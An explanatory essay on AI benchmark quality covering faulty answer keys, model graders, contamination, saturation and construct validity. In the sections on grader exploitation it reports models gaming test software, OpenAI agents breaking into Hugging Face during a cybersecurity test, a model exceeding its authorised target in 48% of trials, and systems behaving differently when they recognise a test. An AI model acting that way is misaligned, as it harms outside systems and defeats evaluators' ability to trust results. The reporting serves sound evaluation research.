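A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Experts wrote and vetted the problems, but many still contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, released on 12 June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the first three tiers and 12 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. It removed another 12, leaving 338.

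The effect on scores could be large. Before the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 17% on Tier 4 at its "xhigh" setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's model profile, *GPT-5.2*, lists 32% on the corrected version. The comparison is rough because Epoch may have used different settings. But 17% was 8 problems out of 48, and 8 out of the 41 private problems that remain would be only 20%, so removing bad problems can't explain most of the rise. The best score on the corrected Tier 4 is now 100%, which no model could have reached with correct mathematics while some answer keys were wrong.

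Epoch had found several kinds of fault before the audit. In January 2026 it discovered that the grader for one Tier 4 problem had rejected correct solutions, and that another problem was worded incorrectly. A public sample problem contained an error too, though several models had correctly answered the question as printed. Connection errors also affected 8 of the 48 problems in a Tier 4 run where Grok 4 scored 2%, and Epoch generally had to count these as wrong.

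### Finding wrong keys by agreement between models

Checking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for signs that an item needs checking. One sign is that several strong models give the same answer, but it differs from the answer key.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. One of these questions was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key was that both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the extra spending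 cancels out the import.

Gema, Leang and colleagues had already covered 34 of the 69 disputed questions in an expert review for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They found faults ranging from copying errors to more complex mistakes. In virology, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors, though the rate in one subject is weak evidence about the others. Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong keys among the other 35 and couldn't resolve the last six. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

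So nearly every flagged key was wrong, but the method missed many other wrong keys. Of the 85 keys that the expert review corrected in the comparison, the twelve models had unanimously disagreed with only 34. Correcting the keys that the method flagged also can't change the models' ranking, because it raises every model's score by the same 61 questions, or about 1.1 points. A wrong key can change the ranking only if the models disagree with one another on that question, and a search for unanimity misses those keys.

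The method can also flag a correct key as wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which used questions about images, found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their errors had been unrelated. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, when all eight candidate answers agreed, they were marked wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on a much harder one. Some of those cases may reflect bad keys, but it isn't safe to assume that most do.

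The method therefore works best on tests where the models make few mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 keys are wrong and the models unanimously disagree with 8 of those. If the models also share a mistake on one item whose key is correct, 8 of the 9 disputed keys are wrong. If the test is harder and they share mistakes on 50 such items, only 8 of the 58 are. People still have to check each disputed key, as Yue and Vance did, to avoid replacing correct keys with the models' wrong answers.

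Checking only the questions that models get "wrong" introduces another bias, because it misses incorrect answer keys that match the models' answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) partly avoided this in an audit of a medical test. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 answer keys without seeing other models' answers, including the keys to 60 questions that all twelve tested models had got right. It objected to 136 keys, and 125 of those objections survived review by a second reviewer told to defend the key. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two models that had been tied. The auditor may still make the same mistakes as the models it is checking.

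A ranking isn't always so robust. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after corrections. Models score so highly on this test that a few items can move them many places. Many of its faults were in the grading, where a program might reject "$4.00" because the answer key had "4". To find faulty items, the researchers look for ones that don't fit the usual pattern, such as those that strong models miss and weaker models get right. This method doesn't require the models to agree. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the items it flagged.

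### Models as graders

Model graders can solve the "$4.00" problem, but they have their own biases. They tend to favour longer answers, and when comparing two answers, they may favour the one that comes first or the one a related model wrote.

A grader's mistakes also distort the differences between scores. If it rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, then

measured score = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

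where s is the true score. With a at 5% and b at 10%, a true score of 80% becomes 78%, while a true score of 30% becomes 35.5%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 50 points to 42.5, and adding more items won't restore it.

How well graders agree with people depends heavily on the task. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models voted on whether the final answer in a conversation about images matched a reference answer. The majority vote agreed with human judgement on 96% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single model. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%.

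The results for legal work were much less reassuring. *LegalScope* (2026) compared a model's marks with those of two practising Chinese lawyers. The correlation was 0.91 on exam questions with reference answers, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.31 on prompts from real cases. It rose to 0.70 when the researchers averaged the marks for each of the 28 groups of answers, so the grading model was better at comparing models than at judging single answers. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only ten real-case prompts, but they show that good agreement on exam questions doesn't guarantee good agreement on casework.

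Raw agreement can also flatter a grader. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time without checking anything. Researchers correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The careless grader gets a kappa of 0, while the panel of eleven models got 0.92. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so 26 of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field. Graders that follow fixed rules can fail too. Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

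### Benchmark Reviews and item-by-item results

Most people who read a benchmark score have no time to audit the test behind it. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a way to provide consistent information about benchmark quality. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed", while four others lacked enough information for a verdict. The reviews can warn readers away from bad tests, but Epoch also makes its own benchmarks, which someone else should review.

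Outsiders could do much more of this work if evaluators published results item by item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks them to release each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The researchers have built an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. They used it to examine 1,000 puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles fell into groups according to the animal in the correct answer, which suggests that scores partly reflected the models' tendency to name certain animals rather than their ability to deduce the answer.

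One objection is that published items may end up in training data. According to the proposal, evaluators can hold some items back, restrict access or delay the release, and open records make it easier for developers to filter test questions out. Evaluators also don't need to run the models again, because they already have the responses, though converting and checking the files takes work. These are reasonable answers, but a delayed release doesn't help someone who has to choose a model now.

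Evaluators who must keep their questions secret could still publish which numbered items each model got right. They could even publish just the correlation, r, between two models' results, because Miller gives a formula that recovers the paired standard error from it:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

In the 200-item example, r is about 0.74, and the formula again gives 2.0 points. A reader could then judge whether the rival's lead was more than luck.

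## Why do benchmarks stop being useful?

A benchmark can stop being useful even if its answer key is perfect. If the five best models all score between 96% and 97%, the test can no longer show which is best. This is called saturation, and it is good news if the models have mastered the task. But scores can rise for four reasons, and only one is an improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure.

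| Cause | Why the score rose | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Real progress | The model got better at what the test is meant to measure | The score holds up on new items and on other tests of the same ability |
| Contamination | The model met the items or their answers in training | The score falls on new items made in the same way |
| Tuning to the test | Developers made choices that suit this kind of item | The score holds up on new items of the same kind, but not on different tests of the ability |
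| Exploiting the grader | The model found a way to earn points without the intended skill | The score falls once someone closes the loophole |

These signs aren't conclusive. New items may be harder than the old ones, as they were when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, and several causes can affect a single score.

Some benchmarks stop being useful because AI systems have really improved at what they test. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar turn-based environments, where it has to explore and work out the goal itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Memorized answers would be little help in an environment the model had never encountered.

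### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, using 14 properties such as age, size and who wrote the items. They drew many of the benchmarks from developers' own reports and took the scores from public leaderboards.

They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, they call it stagnation, because a better kind of model may separate the field again. To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide it by the standard error of the difference:

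R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

That count depends on an unusual way of calculating a score's standard error. The standard error normally shrinks as the number of items, n, grows, but Akhtar and colleagues replaced n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 items and the fifth best scores 85%. With the square root, the index is about 0.8 and the benchmark counts as saturated, whereas with all 400 items, the gap is more than two standard errors and the index is about 0.01.

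When the researchers used the full number of items, the benchmarks' ranking changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stalled.

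Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant by itself, and the 43% may be more striking, since it means that many benchmarks saturate within two years. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index.

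Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps. They acknowledge, however, that the types of curation differed significantly in age, so the evidence is promising but doesn't yet establish the effect.

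### Whether secrecy helps

The study concludes that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation, which seems to contradict Hernández-Orallo's advice to keep test items secret.

The evidence for it is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%, so a study of this size might not detect even a very large benefit.

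Even with better data, the finding wouldn't refute the advice to keep test items secret. Secrecy is meant to keep models from learning the answers, but a test can saturate even if they don't. If models really master a secret test, their scores will bunch together at the top as they would on a public one, though readers will have good reason to believe the scores. Designers shouldn't expect a test to last longer just because its items are hidden.

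### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to search the training data for the test items, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. Only people with access to the data can do this, and the search misses paraphrases and translations. Some benchmark makers add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test files and remove them from the training data. The string protects a test only if developers search for it and every copy of the test still contains it.

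Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can give it the start of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to text, they can also test whether it favours the published order of the items. A model that has never seen the test file should not assign a higher probability to that order than to a random one. The chance that such a model would rank the published order above all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100.

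A third approach compares scores on old and new questions. Some researchers use questions written before and after the model's training data ends. Others write a new version of the test, as Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They suspected that models had memorised parts of GSM8K, a public test of grade-school mathematics, so they had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. They matched this set, GSM1k, to the original in features such as the number of solution steps and how often people answered correctly.

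Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests they had memorized some of it. But the relationship was loose, and the strongest models of the time dropped little or not at all. Every model could still solve a good share of problems it had never seen, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not account for all of the models' ability.

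GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest because its problems are far too easy for current models. Newer evidence concerns software repair, where the answer is code that may have been public for years.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, was for a time the standard coding test in announcements of new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for abandoning it.

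The first was faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another, the programmer's original change had fixed three bugs, and the model was tested on all three but told about only one.

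OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which now looks too low.

If nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. Yet Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. It failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. Some may have been passable after all, since a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the style of a project. The other explanation is memorization, which was OpenAI's second reason.

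OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every item for up to 15 turns, using different approaches to draw out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

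All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the problem for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only an item's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of items affected, and a model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out on its own.

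OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, because an audit of the 731 public tasks had found about 30% of them broken. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable cases at 15% to 24%. Switching to a newer test had reduced the contamination but not the faulty grading.

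### Tuning to the test

Developers can raise a score even when no test items have leaked. They might train a model on thousands of exercises in the same format, or try several versions and release the one that scores best, as Meta did with the chatbot it entered on Arena. Every item in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 Python projects, so a developer could gain points by making a model unusually familiar with those projects. New items from the same projects wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to test the model on other software.

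Tuning is hard to tell apart from legitimate elicitation. In a board-game benchmark run by Epoch AI, the scaffold condenses the record of a session when it reaches a set length. Allowing a longer record lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 13 percentage points and raised Claude Fable 5's by about 12. For a while, Epoch ran every model at two lengths and reported the better result, which is fair because it treats all models alike. But if only one company searches for its best setting, its model may look better than rivals whose settings nobody adjusted.

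The same question arises for GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the model with more than one scaffold, and this score came from one that let the model reuse its earlier reasoning. That feature would help with almost any long task, so it looks more like elicitation than tuning. But a reader comparing Astra with another model needs to know whether the other model had the same feature.

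Developers don't always provide such details. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics complained that OpenAI's system card gave almost no information about one internal test and omitted even the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation for figures that change around a launch, saying that the model version, scaffold and grading are often still changing in the final hours. Chen proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score. This would take little effort and help readers recognise tuning.

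### Points without the intended skill

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a benchmark meant to measure whether a model can learn on the job, using an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The model plays ten times and can take notes. Its score is the better of its last two games, out of 21 objectives. In July 2026 Epoch AI found that frontier models didn't improve even over 30 games.

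Then GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It used one very powerful card to avoid most of the difficulties of travel and fatigue, which were a large part of what Epoch AI wanted to test. Earlier models had played the card too, but none had used it to its full effect. Epoch banned the card and checked several other strong models, whose scores hardly changed.

Astra didn't cheat, since the card is part of the game and the best of the human players Epoch recruited for comparison also relied on it. Finding the trick was arguably a good example of learning from experience. But a test that rewards one discovery so heavily can't show how well a model handles the rest of the game, so the ban makes sense. Models have since improved without the card. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two.

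In other cases, the model exploits the grading instead of doing the task. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites a METR report on models that exploited the test software or the visible test cases. It warns that such examples don't show how common the behaviour is. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch guards against one form of this behaviour by deleting each project's later history, where a model could otherwise look up the fix a human wrote.

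A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would overstep its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

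Systems that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which makes the result weaker evidence of what they would do anywhere else.

### Newer and harder items

One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. LiveBench, for example, takes its questions from recent sources, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. But scores from different months then come from different questions, and even careful attempts to match difficulty can be off by several points. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving old and new models the same fresh questions, if the old models are still available.

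Programs can also generate unlimited test items, for instance by putting new names and quantities into a fixed template. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising particular answers, but the model can still do so by learning the template. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 templated benchmarks and the others.

Harder items keep a benchmark useful for longer, but not by as much as they used to. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Hard items are also expensive to write and easy to write incorrectly, as Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath showed.

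### Problems nobody has solved

The hardest benchmark questions are those no one has answered. A model can't have memorised a solution no one has found, and solving even one such problem shows more than another point on an exam. Because answers to open questions are hard to mark, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems and a similar set called HorizonMath use problems whose solutions are easy to verify. In HorizonMath, a program can check the number, formula or construction that a model proposes. This makes the grading dependable but excludes many questions that call for a general proof.

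*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included such questions. It collected 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics, ranging from a conjecture of 1742 to a question first posed in 2025. Seven models had up to 12 hours for each problem, with a computer but no internet access. Four models then independently judged every answer on whether it solved the problem and, if not, how much progress it had made.

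GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14% of problems judged solved, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 7%. One problem Astra solved concerned the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate of the disorder in structures such as ice. The question was whether the estimate's error disappears as each point in a network gets more connections, however large the network is. Other models proved special cases or left a gap in the argument. Astra found a bound that didn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted it.

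The judges often disagreed elsewhere. Two credited Astra with 15 and 13 solutions, and the other two with nine each. All four judges were also contestants, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each passed more of their own answers than any other judge did. The differences of a few problems are too small to prove favouritism, but they are a good reason to have human experts check the claimed solutions. Astra's lead is more certain than its 14% score, because every judge ranked it first.

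The percentage is also hard to interpret because some problems stay open after generations of experts have failed to solve them, while others stay open because hardly anyone has tried. Without knowing which are which, a reader can't tell how impressive 14% is. Each open problem also works only once, because a published solution turns it into an ordinary test question whose answer later models may learn.

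In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies were harming the subject by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

For most of the history of mathematics, solving a famous problem was a good sign that understanding had grown, because it usually required developing ideas that others could learn and apply elsewhere. An AI system, however, might produce a correct proof that no one learns much from, and a company that wants a headline has little reason to spend months making the proof clear. McCarthy made a similar complaint about computer chess.

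On the other hand, few tests are as hard to fake as an unsolved problem. OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force answered a question that had defeated experts, and a computer has checked the proof. Unlike another right answer to an exam question, the result is also valuable in itself, and mathematicians can study the proof for any ideas it contains.

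The medallists' objection does little to weaken the case for using open problems to measure problem-solving. It applies much more to the claim that a list of solved problems proves a system can do what mathematicians do, because mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain the answers to other people. A benchmark could try to cover those skills too, but experts would have to judge the results by hand, which is slow.

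## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Benchmarks have names like "reasoning", "language understanding" and "bias", and readers naturally assume that the scores measure what the names describe. But the makers of a set of unsolved problems can call it a test of "mathematical ability" even though it tests only part of what mathematicians do. Psychologists had the same difficulty with their tests in the 1950s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their answer.

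### Evidence that a test deserves its name

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who tests workers with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful, not about skill with blocks itself, and can check the prediction directly. A psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety can't check that claim directly, because nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to compare the test with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed treating the claim like any other scientific theory. The psychologist states what anxiety should be related to, predicts how the scores will behave, and checks the predictions. They called this web of expected relations a nomological network.

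Suppose a team writes 200 word problems, calls the set "mathematical reasoning" and gives it to 50 language models. The table shows four kinds of evidence that would help to justify the name. (The terms "convergent" and "discriminant" date from 1959.)

| Evidence | What the team hopes to find | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The problems cover everything the team's definition includes, in sensible proportions | All the problems come from one school exam |
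| Convergent | Models that do well also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning, including tests in a different format | The tests rank the models differently |
| Discriminant | The ranking is much less like the ranking on a history quiz | The scores predict history results as well as they predict other mathematics results |
| Predictive | The scores forecast later success at work that needs mathematical reasoning, such as checking an engineer's calculations | The forecasts are no better than guesses |

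The errors models make can also help show whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score may not mean they are weak at mathematics. If coaching raises scores on a test of intellectual ability but doesn't improve schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of that ability.

Correlations can put rough limits on how much of the variation in scores reflects the ability a test is meant to measure. Suppose a team defines mathematical reasoning as independent of reading skill, but its test correlates 0.4 with a reading test. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so, leaving aside random error, at least 16% of the variation in scores comes from something other than mathematical reasoning. If the test also correlates 0.6 with experts'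 marks for written proofs, then probably at least 36% does reflect mathematical reasoning. That would put the share between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is less certain, because the experts' marks may partly depend on reading skill.

When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. A test can also support one conclusion without supporting another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

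### The argument against "general" benchmarks

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can stand for vision or language in general, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents for a particular purpose. Expanding the dataset wouldn't change this. They compare such benchmarks to a museum that the Muppet Grover visits in a 1974 children's book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but alongside rooms such as the Tall Hall and the Carrot Room it has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

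ImageNet and GLUE each cover only part of the ability they are used to measure. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and rejected many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The resulting set didn't cover how context changes what a sentence conveys, which is a large part of understanding language. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

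A finite sample can represent something much larger. A poll of 1,000 people can represent a whole country if the pollster can define the population and sample it fairly. Nobody can do that for "language understanding", and choosing test items for convenience is a poor substitute. But psychologists developed construct validity partly for cases like this, where no agreed list of content exists. People trust thermometers without testing them on every hot object, because the readings fit so well with other things they know about heat. The museum argument therefore shows that a dataset's size and variety don't establish that it measures a general ability. Researchers can still defend a broad name with convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence, all of which has to come from outside the dataset.

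Raji and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors or writing test cases that systematically cover known difficulties.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark makers provide evidence that their benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and human reviewers kept 445. The 29 reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark, including how its makers defined the quality they wanted to measure, where the items came from, and how they scored the answers.

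About 22% of the papers didn't define what their benchmark was meant to measure. Another 37% gave a definition that experts would dispute, as they might with "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

The test items were often poorly chosen too. The makers of 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, and those of another 12% relied on it entirely. Bean and colleagues give an example that would affect the "mathematical reasoning" test. The American exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore wouldn't show how well it handles larger numbers.

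The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the quality precisely, and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that quality and nothing else. If the answer format is difficult, for instance, test the format separately.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
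7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the quality being tested.
8. Argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, the school mathematics test. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics problems, but are less comfortable with its use as evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has separated the three.

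The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. More importantly, a paper without a definition may still describe a good test. Finding out whether benchmarks measure different things requires comparing their scores.

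### Which names held up

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks under 11 names, such as reasoning, knowledge and bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If the names are accurate, benchmarks that share a name should correlate strongly, and more strongly than benchmarks with different names.

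| Name | Do benchmarks with this name agree? | Do they differ from benchmarks with other names? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning and knowledge | Yes | Not from each other |
| Refusal (declining harmful requests) | Often not | Yes, but they rank models in nearly the opposite order from over-refusal |
| Bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour | Less than they track capability benchmarks | Often not |

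Summarisation did best among the capability names. Reasoning and knowledge passed the convergent test but failed the discriminant one, because a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on knowledge benchmarks about as well as on other reasoning benchmarks. A statistical model with a single ability for both reasoning and knowledge also predicted answers to individual items about as well as a model with two.

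Desai and colleagues also count refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) as a success in measuring different things. The two scores aren't interchangeable, since a developer who looked only at refusal could end up with a model that refuses nearly everything. But a single tendency to refuse would produce the same reversed rankings, by raising one score and lowering the other. Elsewhere in the study, Desai and colleagues ignore the sign of a correlation when they judge whether two benchmarks are distinct. By that standard, this pair is weak evidence of two separate qualities.

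The study's most useful result may be about BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In the study, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as the only bias score for a new model, so an apparent improvement in fairness may only be an improvement in reasoning.

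Scoring methods also affected the rankings. Whether two benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by a model, predicted their correlation about twice as strongly as whether they were named after the same ability. If several "mathematical reasoning" tests are all multiple choice, their agreement may partly reflect skill at multiple choice.

Reasoning and knowledge may still be different things in a language model. They may rise together because developers improve both in each new model, just as shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for a general level of ability. They also point out that safety benchmarks may disagree for good reasons, since a word like "bias" covers several different problems. Their results show that the scores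 don't separate reasoning from knowledge, so a company has little basis for claiming from these benchmarks alone that its model improved at one and not the other.

### A formal model of the abilities behind scores

Instead of starting from the names, a researcher can ask which abilities would best explain the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, did this for 4,395 models and 19 short tests, on subjects such as sarcasm, logical deduction and counting objects. It starts from the standard latent factor model:

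x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, L gives how strongly each ability affects each test, and e is the error specific to each test. In the running example, large numbers in L linking one ability to all the mathematics tests would be convergent evidence, and a small number linking that ability to the history quiz would be discriminant evidence.

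When Kearns fitted this model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. That factor was related to model size (the number of parameters). Kearns concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken size for an ability, and proposed a "structured" model in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores. He also replaced the straight-line relation between abilities and scores with an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

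The S-shaped curve, more than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When he used the curve without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when he used both. The thesis therefore doesn't show that the dominant factor merely reflected size.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a test left out of the analysis. The structured model had a lower average error than the main alternative, 1.16 compared with 1.47, and predicted scores more accurately on 12 of the 19 tests. But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap came from one test.

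The thesis shows one way to separate abilities from test-specific error, which Desai and colleagues' comparison of rankings doesn't attempt. It is less helpful for naming those abilities. Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing which tests went together, describing one as covering tasks that need several steps of reasoning, and another researcher could describe the same results differently. A stronger study would specify the abilities in advance and check them on new kinds of task, since all 19 tests here were multiple choice.

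### What a developer can claim without the name

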